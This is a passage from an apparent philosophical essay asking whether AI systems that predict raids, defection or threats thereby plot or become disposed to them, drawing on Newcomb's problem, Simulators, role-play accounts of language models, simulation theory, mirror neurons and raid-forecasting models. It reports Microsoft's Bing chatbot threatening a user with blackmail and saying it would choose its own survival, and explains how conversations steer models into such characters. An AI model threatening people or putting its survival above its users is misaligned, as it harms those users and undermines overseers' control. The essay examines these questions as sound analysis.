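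A table could do the village forecaster's job too. If the forecast depends on forty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the leader and his cousin are on speaking terms, the table needs 2⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. Each row lists the men, the probability and the target. Someone might have filled in the rows by simulating every possible quarrel, in which case the weighing of the raid took place then, perhaps years ago. On the night of the forecast, the machine only looks up a row. A live simulation would print the same forecast, so comparing forecasts with raids cannot show which method the machine uses, and good prediction alone cannot establish step 3.

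Block's machine could not physically be built. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words, and even the small share that make sense would be far too many to store. A network that predicts new text well must have found something more compact than a table. In *Simulators*, an influential essay on what text predictors are, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) compares this to physics. With unlimited examples from every starting condition, one could predict by counting outcomes, but where there are regularities, a short law can replace the table.

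That makes pure lookup an unlikely explanation of success in new situations, but it does not show that the compact rule is the raiders' own reasoning. A system could apply a compact rule such as "Raids follow a cattle theft within two weeks unless the elders have paid compensation" to villages it has never seen, without weighing anything from a raider's point of view.

### Copies of people

Perfect prediction might leave no room for such shortcuts. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks what would distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. Both would respond to every situation exactly as you would, so he finds no operational difference between them and no grounds for calling one of them you and the other a mere model.

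Aaronson's main example is Newcomb's problem. A Predictor offers you two closed boxes, and you may open the first alone or both. The second box always holds $1,000. The first holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor foresaw that you would open only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would open both. The Predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong. Opening both seems to gain you $1,000 whatever the first box holds, yet the people who open only the first leave with $1,000,000.

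Aaronson explains how opening one box could be rational. You can base your choice on anything you like, such as whether the name of some childhood friend has an odd number of letters, so a Predictor that is reliable whatever you base it on must have access to everything about you that could matter. He calls predicting your choice "you-complete", after the computer scientists' term for a problem whose solution would solve all the others in its class. He thinks such a Predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another you. While you are deciding, you can't rule out that you are the simulation, and if you are, your choice causes the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

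Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, independently proposed a similar solution. He states explicitly that the simulation creates another conscious being only if a functionalist view of consciousness is right. Block's table is also a difficulty for the argument. A table of your responses to every possible situation would pass any behavioural test, but few people would call it a copy of you, and an engineer who opened the machine would see the difference at once.

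There may also be physical obstacles. Aaronson treats it as an open scientific question whether anyone could learn enough about a living brain to predict it this well without destroying it, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. Counterfactual quantum computation, a technique for learning what a computer would output without running it in the ordinary sense, raises a different challenge. According to *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research foundation FQxI, work on this technique by Hayden and colleagues may undermine the advice to assume that you are the simulation. The challenge is speculative, but it gives some reason to doubt that whoever has the prediction must have run the person.

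The argument for copying is stronger when the prediction is of a new idea. According to a discussion of Newcomb's problem on the website Constructor Theory, a perfect predictor is compatible with human creativity. The creation of knowledge is unpredictable only in the sense that nobody can know the new idea before it exists. A machine that predicts the idea in full has therefore produced it. If the raiders are about to invent a trick for getting past the dogs, a forecast that describes the trick contains a workable plan for it, but a forecast that they will find some way past the dogs does not.

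Most useful forecasts are of that vaguer kind and don't require a copy of anyone. In Newcomb's problem, even accuracy slightly better than chance can matter. Let p be the probability that the Predictor is right about you. If you treat your choice as evidence of what it predicted, opening one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and opening both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Opening one box is therefore better when p exceeds 0.5005. (People who open both boxes reject this calculation because the money is already in place.) A Predictor could probably do better than 0.5005 by finding out what you once told a friend about the puzzle, and you would have no reason to suspect that you were a simulation inside it.

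The village forecaster is closer to this second Predictor. It gave a probability of 0.8, and if its probabilities are accurate, the predicted event will not happen in one out of five such cases. It can therefore be accurate without capturing whatever finally settles a man's decision that night. Insurers predict next year's car crashes without modelling any particular driver's mind, and a forecaster of raids could in principle work much the same way.

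A related worry is that AI systems might create people by accident. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that to predict Uranus's orbit closely enough for its deviations to reveal Neptune, astronomers had to calculate where a simplified Uranus would be from moment to moment. An AI looking for the most accurate model of the people around it might calculate simplified versions of them in the same way. Yudkowsky argues that the best model may be detailed enough to be a person, though not the same person as the original. If the AI tries out and discards many such models, it may create and end huge numbers of people. According to Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of catastrophe "mindcrime", in which a machine's code contains enormous numbers of trapped conscious beings.

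Yudkowsky wants a test that developers could apply to a model before running it. The test would return 0 only for computations that are definitely not people and could return 1 for anything else, so it might reject harmless models but would never approve a person. He had no useful test to offer. One objection is that a model full of averages and abstractions would not be conscious. Yudkowsky replies that this would be convenient, but that nobody knows it to be true. Readers commenting on the essay also distinguish running a model of a person from working out what the model would do without running it.

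His reply is a good reason for caution when the people in the model might be harmed. But it gives little support to step 3, because a defender of that step has to show that plotting does take place in the forecaster, and ignorance about abstract models doesn't show that. Even a fully conscious raider inside the forecaster couldn't raid anyone, since his plotting could only change a probability.

### What turns a model into a tendency

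Step 4 concerns dispositions, which philosophers have often analysed as conditionals. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a forecaster is disposed to raid if it would start recruiting given the chance.

How an object would respond to a test doesn't always show which dispositions it has. A glass packed in thick foam doesn't break when struck, but it is still fragile, because the foam only masks the fragility. The philosopher C. B. Martin described an opposite case, in which a device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would give a shock if touched, even though it is dead when nothing is touching it.

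Tests of AI systems can go wrong in both ways. A filter that blocks threatening messages hides any tendency the model has to write them, and the tendency reappears when someone removes the filter. Sornette and colleagues think post-training reweights patterns without removing any, so in effect they treat it as packing, which protects a glass but leaves it fragile. Post-training might instead resemble tempering, which makes the glass itself tougher. A test can also create the tendency it is meant to detect, as Martin's device does. If the instructions tell a model to be a ruthless commander, they may have produced the tendency behind its threats.

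In step 4, "easily made disposed" means that a forecaster could easily be given a disposition to raid that it does not yet have. It is like an iron nail, which is not a magnet but becomes one after a few strokes with a magnet, whereas no amount of stroking will magnetise a wooden peg. How easily the forecaster can be changed depends on what the change requires, which could be one sentence of instructions, a few thousand training examples or a new network.

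Having a model of a behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for being disposed to perform it. Wasps attack anyone who disturbs their nest, presumably without a model of wasp behaviour. A hunter may predict exactly where a deer will run without any tendency to run there himself, and he is too slow to keep up with it. A detective who works out whom a murderer will attack next is capable of committing the murder, but she uses the prediction to post a guard. An actor comes closer than either to performing the behaviour, since he says the murderer's words every night in the murderer's voice. He doesn't kill anyone because the knife is a prop and the script ends the scene.

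Before the owner of such a model is disposed to the behaviour, three things have to be added:

1. The prediction concerns the system itself, so that it is about what the system will do next.
2. The output reaches some means of action.
3. Something selects that output over the alternatives.

Suppose the village council connects its forecaster to a messaging tool. If the system sends its usual forecasts, it warns the neighbours of a raid rather than helping to carry one out. The council then asks it to predict the next message that the owner of this account will send, and the software sends whatever the system answers. The system is now predicting its own conduct, and each prediction comes true because the software sends it. Whether the system predicts a call to arms or a wedding invitation, the prediction will be correct, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either one.

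Something other than the prediction has to determine which message is sent, perhaps a goal, a history of rewards, the kinds of message in the training data, or a simple rule such as "send the likeliest message". If a council member picks one of ten drafts, the system supplies the capability but the council member makes the selection. RAID, the military forecasting system, worked the same way, since a commander could use or ignore its suggestions.

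None of these additions requires the machine to plot internally. A lookup table with a messaging tool and a rule for sending could assemble a raiding party as effectively as a simulation. Step 4 can therefore be true of a system when step 3 is false. The reverse is possible too, as with the conscious raider who can only alter a probability.

### Predicting words and producing them

Most forecasting systems need deliberate engineering before running their model of a behaviour counts as performing it. Language models need much less, because when a base model predicts a character's words by sampling, the same computation also writes them.

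The probability the model assigns to an action then becomes the rate at which the model takes it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 2% of people in a certain position would respond with a threat. If developers place the model in that position and sample its responses, it will make a threat in about 2% of runs. Over a hundred independent runs, the chance of at least one threat is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This can happen even if the model has no wish to threaten anyone. If the software instead always chose the most likely response, and that response was peaceful, the same network would never make a threat.

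Predicting the leader's letter amounts to writing it only when the prediction takes the form of the leader's own words. If someone instead asks a language model how likely the leader is to send a threat, the network may be able to give a number without composing a threat. Even when the prediction is in the leader's words, a model can score well at predicting real letters and still write unrealistic ones, as Greenblatt's constructions show.

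The second qualification is that the probabilities depend on who is supposed to be writing. A model might give a threat a probability of 0.8 when the raiders' leader is writing and 0.001 when the Assistant is, and both could be good predictions. Knowledge of raiders doesn't by itself raise the second probability, which depends on what the network has learned about characters like the Assistant and how the conversation has shaped the Assistant so far.

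A conversation can quickly change the character a model plays, because each word the model samples becomes part of the text it continues. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how a user can lead a model, deliberately or not, into a part its designers never intended. The designers' description of the character is short, and the growing conversation can extend or overwrite it. They cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 reportedly threatened one user with blackmail and told another that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to protect itself are both familiar characters in the training data, so a conversation that sets up a scene for either one makes the model likely to produce that character's lines.

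### Who is acting

We can attribute a chatbot's threat to the network, the character or the whole system. In *Simulators*, janus separates the network, which is the simulator, from the characters and scenes it generates, which are simulacra. The relation is like that between the laws of physics and the things that obey them. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student. Similarly, a threat in a model's output is evidence about the character that the text has set up, and the same network would just as readily continue the text of that character's enemy.

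This leads janus to a "prediction orthogonality thesis", the claim that a model aiming only to predict can simulate agents pursuing any goals, with any degree of skill up to the model's limit. A better predictor need not produce more effective agents, since it has to predict foolish people and the weather as well. It also need not help its characters reach their goals. If the story calls for an ambitious villain to fail through an oversight, the accurate continuation has him fail.

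The essay also considers a rival view, credited to the writer Gwern, that the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. If a model cared about predicting text, we would expect it to steer conversations towards easily predictable text and to resist being switched off, since it can't predict anything when it is off. But pre-training never evaluates the consequences of text the model produces, so it doesn't reward such steering. The essay finds no evidence of a separate agent playing the roles.

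That argument depends on how developers trained the model. Reinforcement learning does sample a model's outputs and reward some of them. *Simulators* contrasts it with prediction training and says that in reinforcement learning, the trained network and the agent it produces are usually the same thing. Today's assistants have had both kinds of training. The essay also assumes that prediction training produces a network with no aim other than prediction, but lists whether it does among its open questions.

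Shanahan and colleagues draw on *Simulators* but prefer to describe a chatbot in theatrical terms, as an improvising performer who has not settled on a single part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the chatbot generates that answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well, because it never had one object in mind. In their view, it also has a range of characters in mind rather than a single one, and that range narrows as the conversation continues.

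Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, and that a chatbot's threat reveals no hidden agenda, because it is "role-play all the way down". The chatbot does act, but not on its own behalf. Playing a role can still require much of the information processing that the real behaviour involves. They imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the chatbot must keep track of what each customer doesn't know, and lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A functionalist could reasonably say that the chatbot has carried out the calculating part of deception, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

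Neither view is very reassuring about step 4. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who sends real money to a real account takes little comfort in learning that the system was only playing a swindler. They write that once the system has email or a bank account, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one begins to look moot. Their paper is about base models, and they are unsure how well the metaphor applies after fine-tuning, which may start to remove the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

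They also mention that letting a chatbot write its object down in a private note is an easy way to make it commit to one object in twenty questions. A written note can also commit a system to a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a file of observations, plans and goals in ordinary English, and the software consults the model about that file to decide what the agent does next. One agent's description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans.

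Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, by Stalnaker's standard, this agent wants the party to happen, because it is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. Philosophers who think desire requires conscious feeling would disagree, but the agent has the disposition on either view. The disposition belongs to the model, file and software together. The language model alone had no particular tendency to throw parties, and it would have helped to plan something else if the file had contained a different sentence.

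## Whether people predict others by using their own decision-making

People predict one another's decisions every day, and they also make decisions of their own. If predicting a decision involves making it internally in some way, the overlap should show up in people, whose mistakes, injuries and brain activity psychologists have studied for decades.

The modern debate began in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed that people predict others by using their own minds as a model. Alvin Goldman became an influential defender of this view, which philosophers call *simulation theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, last revised 2017), its main idea is that we need no general knowledge of what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them".

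### Working out whether an ally will defect

Suppose the headman across the river expects a raid. A neighbour has promised him ten men, and he wonders whether the neighbour will go over to the raiders instead. He knows that the neighbour thinks the raiders will win and cares above all about keeping his herd. On Goldman's version of simulation theory, the headman proceeds roughly like this:

1. He sets aside his own beliefs and wishes, such as his confidence that he can hold the ford.
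2. He imagines believing that the raiders will win and wanting above all to save the herd.
3. He feeds these imagined states into the mechanism that he uses for his own decisions.
4. The mechanism produces a pretend decision to join the raiders.
5. He recognises that state as a decision and attributes it to the neighbour.

The headman doesn't join the raiders. Simulation theorists say that his decision-making has run *offline*, meaning that it used pretend inputs and its output did not lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who stands outside a café, wants a beer and decides to go in. Someone else can imagine wanting the beer and reach the same decision in imagination without going in.

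If this account is right, something close to step 3 is true of people, because the headman has just made a pretend decision to defect using the same machinery he would use to make a real one. But step 4 does not follow, since the pretend decision came from beliefs and wishes he doesn't have, and he did nothing to carry it out.

Gordon thinks the headman does not need to inspect his own mind, which the last stage requires him to do. The headman can instead imagine being the neighbour, as an actor takes on a part, and consider the valley from the neighbour's point of view. To find out whether the neighbour believes the raiders will win, he asks himself, still in character, whether they will win. In Gordon's view, imagining this already represents the neighbour's state of mind, without any further judgement about it.

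### The same forecast from a theory of minds

The main rival to simulation theory is *theory-theory*, according to which people predict each other from a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about minds. That knowledge might include the generalisation that someone who wants an outcome, and believes an action will bring it about, will take that action if nothing interferes. The headman could use this generalisation to reach the same forecast about his neighbour without deciding to defect, even in pretence. Some theory-theorists think children arrive at such generalisations by testing hypotheses, as scientists do, while others think the core of them is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared theory-theory to predicting how an aeroplane will behave by calculating from aerodynamics, and simulation theory to building a model of the plane and trying it out. *Folk Psychology* (2011), a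 defence of theory-theory, calls simulation theory very implausible on the evidence then available.

A headman who relies on a theory could still simulate a neighbour in the broad sense, by working through the neighbour's reasoning one inference at a time. Simulation theorists use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a definition under which the predictor must reuse the mechanism that produces the real mental state, and the result must resemble that state.

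Heal raised an awkward case for this definition, a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow exactly the same logic, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. Such a mind could predict a defection by reasoning just as a defector would, but the mechanism that makes the prediction would never make the mind's own decisions. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft doubt that people are built this way, because a second mechanism would be wasteful and because people's real beliefs affect what they decide in imagination. These reasons concern human minds and may not hold for an AI system.

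Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a way of using a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are similar enough for one to predict another by letting his own mind work through the situation, without knowing how it works, whereas no one is similar enough to a bridge to do this. Because this defence of simulation depends on similarity, it is harder to apply to AI. A language model that predicts what a raider will do may reason as he does, or it may rely on knowledge about him, as Dennett would rely on physics to predict the bridge.

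Heal also limits simulation to reasoning. The headman can work out by simulation what the neighbour will conclude from his beliefs, but if the neighbour has taken a drug, the headman has to know what that drug does to people. For reasons like this, most researchers hold hybrid views, in which people use both simulation and general knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the consensus and adds that the evidence does not yet establish how much each contributes.

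### Mistakes that follow the predictor's own knowledge

If people predict others by simulation, their predictions should be biased towards their own knowledge and desires, because setting aside one's own beliefs takes effort. Their predictions do show this bias. One common form is the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they themselves know.

Young children make a similar mistake in a well-known test. A child watches a doll called Sally put a ball in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the ball. Four-year-olds correctly choose the basket, but three-year-olds choose the box, even though they watched Sally put the ball in the basket.

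In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found signs of the ability in much younger children, 15-month-old infants, using a version of the test that needs no words. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in a green box. The toy then slid into a yellow box, in some cases without the actor noticing. Infants look longer at things they don't expect, and those who had seen the actor miss the move looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was. Goldman and his colleague Jordan explain both results through simulation. On their account, infants only imagine the world as the actor sees it, whereas the spoken test also requires children to judge what Sally believes and hold back their own knowledge.

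These errors fit simulation theory well, but they don't rule out theory-theory. Someone who knows little about another person's beliefs might sensibly start by assuming that people know the obvious facts around them. That assumption would produce many of the same mistakes, even if the predictor didn't reuse their own decision-making.

### Feeling an emotion and recognising it

Brain damage provides a more direct test. If people recognise an emotion by producing it in themselves, someone who loses the ability to feel it should also become worse at recognising it in others. In 2005, Goldman and Sripada reviewed such *paired deficits* and argued that simulation explains them best. Yousefi Heris disputes their conclusion in a doctoral dissertation that examines the links between fear and the amygdala, disgust and the insula, and anger and dopamine.

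Research on disgust shows the strength of the argument and its limits. In 2003, Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and later while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded strongly in both conditions. Huntington's disease, which destroys brain tissue over time, damages the machinery for disgust, among other things. People with the disease find it harder to feel disgust and to recognise it in a face, although they can see normally and still know what disgust is. This is hard to explain with theory-theory, because their knowledge is intact. However, Luca Barlassina pointed out that they can still recognise disgust from visual evidence other than faces, so they must have another way of working it out. He therefore proposed a hybrid account.

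People may mostly use that other way in ordinary life. Saxe and Houlihan (2018), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, argue that a facial expression on its own is ambiguous and noisy evidence, and that observers identify specific emotions by inferring how a person interprets events in the light of her goals, beliefs, moral values and costs. If the neighbour scowls at the headman, the scowl could mean anger, fear or shame, and it helps the headman to know that the raiders' leader visited the neighbour last night. The paired deficits concern faces, which are only a small part of the headman's evidence.

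Researchers disagree about whether people need their own motor system even to recognise facial expressions. One test case is Moebius syndrome, a facial paralysis present from birth. In *Constructing Embodied Emotion with Language*, Gentry revisits the philosopher Fred Adams's argument that if people's concepts depend on their sensory and motor systems, people with impairments in those systems should be worse at categorising things using those concepts. Another paper's answer to the general question is its title, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*.

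### Mirror neurons and their critics

The best-known evidence for simulation came from monkeys. In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma was recording single cells in a part of the brain that controls movement. Some fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do the same. In the most detailed early study, these *mirror neurons* made up 17% of the cells sampled. The team proposed that we understand an action because seeing it activates our own motor representation of it.

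Studies of people provide similar evidence. Becchio (2025), in *Mirror Neurons*, describes a 1995 experiment that used magnetic stimulation of the brain and found that watching an action made the muscles for that action more excitable. In 2010, researchers recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients and found cells that responded both when the patients grasped something or made a facial expression and when they watched someone else do so.

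These experiments also bear on how completely the brain separates watching an action from performing it. The early monkey study found no response to watched actions in the muscles or in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. A later study did find mirror responses in the primary motor cortex. Together with the excitable muscles in people, this suggests that motor preparation can get closer to actual movement than the first results implied, even though people seldom act out everything they see.

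In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, Hickok (2009) argued that mirror neurons may reflect only learned associations between sights and movements. No one had shown that disabling the relevant area makes a monkey worse at understanding actions, and the studies that supporters cited had not measured understanding.

Hickok's most telling human example is an experiment by Catmur, Walsh and Heyes. They stimulated volunteers' brains and measured the response in their hand muscles. At first, watching a video of an index finger moving increased the response in the volunteer's own index finger, and the same held for the little finger. The team then trained volunteers to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After this training, seeing an index finger move increased the response in the little finger. Presumably the volunteers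 could still tell which finger they were watching, so their motor response no longer matched what they recognised. Hickok adds that people who have never played the saxophone can recognise someone playing it, and that most ball games would be impossible if seeing a throw made the other player throw.

Individual cases of brain damage also suggest that recognising actions doesn't require the ability to perform them. Pazzaglia and colleagues tested 21 people with limb apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, and found a correlation of about 0.5 between performing gestures and judging whether others performed them correctly. Yet seven of the 21 had no difficulty with the judgements. Tessari and colleagues tested 22 people with damage to the left side of the brain and found no correlation between recognising actions and using real objects (r = −0.13). One patient used every object correctly but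 recognised only 20% of the actions. Negri and colleagues tested 37 patients and found a correlation of 0.58 between using objects and recognising mimed actions, but again some individuals had kept one ability and lost the other. These individual cases are better evidence than the group correlations, which can arise because an injury often damages neighbouring systems together.

Hickok (2012), in *Do Mirror Neurons Subserve Action Understanding?*, treated the motor account as refuted. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*, complained that researchers had used "action understanding" for several different things, from perceiving a movement to working out why someone made it. In their review, *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) concluded that brain areas with mirror neurons help people process simple features of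 an action, such as the type of grip, but don't help them infer the actor's intentions. They also found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements.

Becchio is more open to the idea that replaying a movement helps people read the actor's intention. A standard objection is that one movement can serve many purposes, so replaying it cannot reveal which purpose the actor has. She answers that people move slightly differently depending on what they intend. A team that included her also reported in 2020 that briefly disrupting a parietal area impaired people's ability to attribute intentions to actions. But this research concerns intentions such as whether to put food in a mouth or in a container. Other intentions, such as a neighbour's plan to change sides, may not show in how the person moves.

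The evidence that people use their own decision-making to predict others' decisions is weaker. Goldman points to a network of brain areas that is active when people remember the past, imagine the future, find their way around or take someone else's perspective. This suggests a common system for imagining other situations, but it doesn't show that the mechanism behind a person's own decisions also produces her predictions of what others will decide.

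### Reading people without sharing their state

Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, the ability to work out what others think and feel, from *affective empathy*, which means sharing those feelings. In a popular account, people with psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness and manipulation, have cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy. According to *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023), early descriptions of psychopathy included an "emotion paradox", in which people understand emotional information but can't use it to guide their behaviour.

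*The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* (2022) supports the first half of this account. Inmates judged what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes, and researchers compared their scores with ratings on a standard psychopathy checklist. The correlation was 0.087, so psychopathy accounted for less than 1% of the variation in test scores. The published p-values imply a sample of about 200. For the part of the checklist that covers shallow feeling and lack of remorse, the correlation was −0.01. Of the 28 correlations between parts of the checklist and parts of the test, only one was significant at the usual threshold, which is about as many as chance would produce. That correlation was positive.

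Choosing a word for a pair of eyes is a narrow test, however, and the broader evidence is mixed. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two recent meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger for affective empathy. Questionnaire results also depend on who answers. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) reports that young people with psychopathic traits describe little or no deficit in their own cognitive empathy, while their parents and teachers report the largest deficits. The popular account therefore exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of empathy. Still, some people with strong psychopathic traits read emotions about as well as anyone else, at least on some tests, and brain-imaging reviews link the two kinds of empathy to separate but interacting networks.

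This counts against the idea that representing a feeling always means having it. But someone who recognises a neighbour's fear without sharing it may find it easier to exploit him, which is one reason researchers have studied how offenders judge vulnerability from a person's gait. The same skill can also be used to protect people, as when a detective predicts a murderer's next victim.

People can also predict choices they would never make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a voter who finds one candidate the obvious choice. To predict an acquaintance's vote, she recalls his remarks, clothes and tastes, tries to imagine being someone like that, and concludes that he will vote for the other candidate. On simulation theory, she reaches this conclusion by imagining being a different person in the voting booth, without changing her own vote.

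### What shared machinery would show about disposition

If further research confirmed simulation theory for decisions as weighty as defection, the headman's forecast would show that his decision-making is capable of producing a decision to defect when given certain beliefs and desires. That capability is unsurprising in someone whose job is to make decisions. His disposition depends on the beliefs and desires he actually has, and if he sets those aside properly when forecasting, the forecast is no evidence about them.

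When a predictor fails to set aside his own wishes, they affect his forecasts. If the headman expects every ally to change sides for three cows, and the allies keep refusing, he may be someone who would change sides for about three cows himself. On simulation theory, a consistent error of this kind is better evidence of what a person would do than a long run of correct forecasts, which is almost the reverse of the four-step argument. The same reasoning could apply to AI systems that predict others with the policy they use to choose their own actions. Such errors are still weak evidence, because a headman who had merely learned a poor theory of allies would make the same mistake.

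Shared machinery would also give some support to the words "easily made disposed" in step 4. If one mechanism both predicts defections and decides on them, injury or training that changes one ability could change the other, as Huntington's disease affects both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces. But it isn't known which way the other ability would change. A headman who spends years predicting traitors might become readier to betray, or he might become better at keeping his allies. The finger-training experiment shows that practice can change the movement people prepare in response to what they see, but it did not test whether people who practise predicting a choice become more likely to make it.

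## Forecasting raids, coalitions and victims without taking part

It is easier to examine how a statistical model makes predictions than how a headman predicts his neighbour's behaviour, because the model's builders can list every number in it. Anthropologists, political scientists and criminologists have built such models for the behaviours in the four-step argument: joining a raid, forming a coalition and choosing a victim. If a model forecasts one of these well and contains nothing like the actors' reasoning, then forecasting it doesn't require that reasoning, at least in the conditions where the model works.

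### Who joins a raid

Glowacki, Isakov and colleagues (2016), in *Formation of raiding parties for intergroup violence*, studied real raids much like those of the imagined village. The Nyangatom are herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan, and small groups of their men raid neighbouring peoples for livestock. A man who wants to marry often has to give the bride's family 30 to 60 cattle. The team interviewed all 91 men of raiding age in one area and recorded 39 raids over three years, averaging seven men each. To map friendships, they showed each man photographs of the others and asked him to choose three to receive a sweet from him anonymously.

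Five men had led raids, and every raid included at least one of the five. To find out what drew in the others, the team fitted this equation:

chance that man i joins raid r = θᵢ + γᵣ + βxᵢᵣ

Here θ is how readily the man goes on raids in general, γ is how attractive that raid was to everyone, x describes who else went, and β measures how much their presence mattered. If a friend who wasn't a leader went, a man's chance of joining rose by about 19 percentage points, a large effect given that the average man joined only about 7% of the raids. A friend who was a leader added about 7 points, and each friend of a friend who went lowered the chance by 1.6 points. Brothers were no more likely than chance to raid together.

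The equation has no separate term for a man's reasons. θ combines his courage, his debts and his wish to marry, and β would be the same whether he followed his friends out of loyalty or fear of looking like a coward.

However, the equation can't forecast a raid as it stands. One of its inputs is which friends went, which nobody knows until the party has formed, and γ can only be estimated from the raid itself. Glowacki and colleagues fitted the equation to past raids and did not test it on later ones. They also mapped the friendships only once, so some may have formed through raiding together. A simpler measure, the number of men who chose a given man to receive a sweet, accounts for 32% of the variation in how often the men raided. A forecaster could use that count in advance, but it wouldn't predict when the next raid would happen.

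Earlier the same year, Isakov, Holcomb and colleagues published a simulation of how raiding parties form, in *Modeling the Role of Networks and Individual Differences in Inter-Group Violence*. Each man has a single number, his probability of agreeing to join a raid if asked. A leader asks several men, those who agree ask their own friends, and the raid goes ahead if enough men join. A man does well if he joins a raid that goes ahead or refuses one that doesn't. Afterwards, each man compares his result with that of another man picked at random and, if the other man did better, copies his probability. The simulation doesn't account for how many cattle anyone brings home.

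The simulation includes recruitment, so researchers can use it to estimate the effects of interference. Suppose a leader asks three men to join a raid, and those who agree ask their friends. One man has ten friends and the other two have four each, with no overlap. If everyone says yes half the time, the leader can expect 1.5 of the three men and 4.5 of their friends to join, for a total of six. If the man with ten friends becomes what Isakov and colleagues call a "saint", someone who always refuses, he doesn't ask his friends either, and the expected total falls to three. If one of the other two becomes a saint instead, it falls only to 4.5. In the full simulation, turning the best-connected 2.5% of a large population into saints could bring the average willingness to raid below half its starting level. Choosing the saints at random had much less effect.

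This is a mechanism model of recruitment, although it represents each man's deliberation only as a probability. A system could therefore satisfy step 2 for how raiding parties grow without any part of it deliberating about whether to join a raid. Isakov and colleagues checked that their artificial friendship networks resembled the real Nyangatom one, but they did not test the simulation's results against real raids.

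### Counting fighters

Chimpanzees also attack neighbouring groups, and the number of adult males in a party is a good predictor of when they will risk it. In playback experiments, researchers play the call of an unfamiliar male through a loudspeaker and watch how the listeners respond. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, the parties that approached the caller had at least three adult males.

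*Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) explained such results with Lanchester's square law, a rule from military theory. The law assumes that each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents. If all fighters are equally good and A and B are the numbers still fighting on each side, A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. When three fight two, the difference is 9 − 4 = 5, so the larger side has the equivalent of √5, or about 2.2, fighters left when the smaller side has none. Three against three would leave nobody. Using data from playback experiments, Wilson and colleagues showed that a model based on this law predicts when chimpanzees are willing to enter a contest. The model also predicts that, when both sides have several members, these chimpanzees should enter only if they outnumber the others by at least 1.5 to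 one.

As Wilson and colleagues note, Lanchester's theory has also helped to explain how humans and several species of ants fight. The theory describes the losses from fighting, which are much the same for anyone who is outnumbered. It is unlikely to describe how ants or army officers decide, because it works for both and they presumably don't decide in the same way. *The Conditions Favoring Between-Community Raiding in Chimpanzees, Bonobos, and Human Foragers* (2016) uses another mathematical model and likewise finds that successful raiding depends mainly on how often parties of very unequal strength are likely to meet.

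Counting the males in a chimpanzee party isn't always enough to predict how it will respond to a call. *Vocal, gestural and locomotor responses of wild chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which researchers played calls to three communities in the Taï National Park in Ivory Coast. The number of males in a party affected its vocal response to strangers, but not to neighbours. A forecaster that had learned from responses to strangers could therefore go wrong when the caller was a neighbour. It could correct the error by also recording whether the listeners knew the caller, without representing what they thought of him.

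### Forecasts made before the violence

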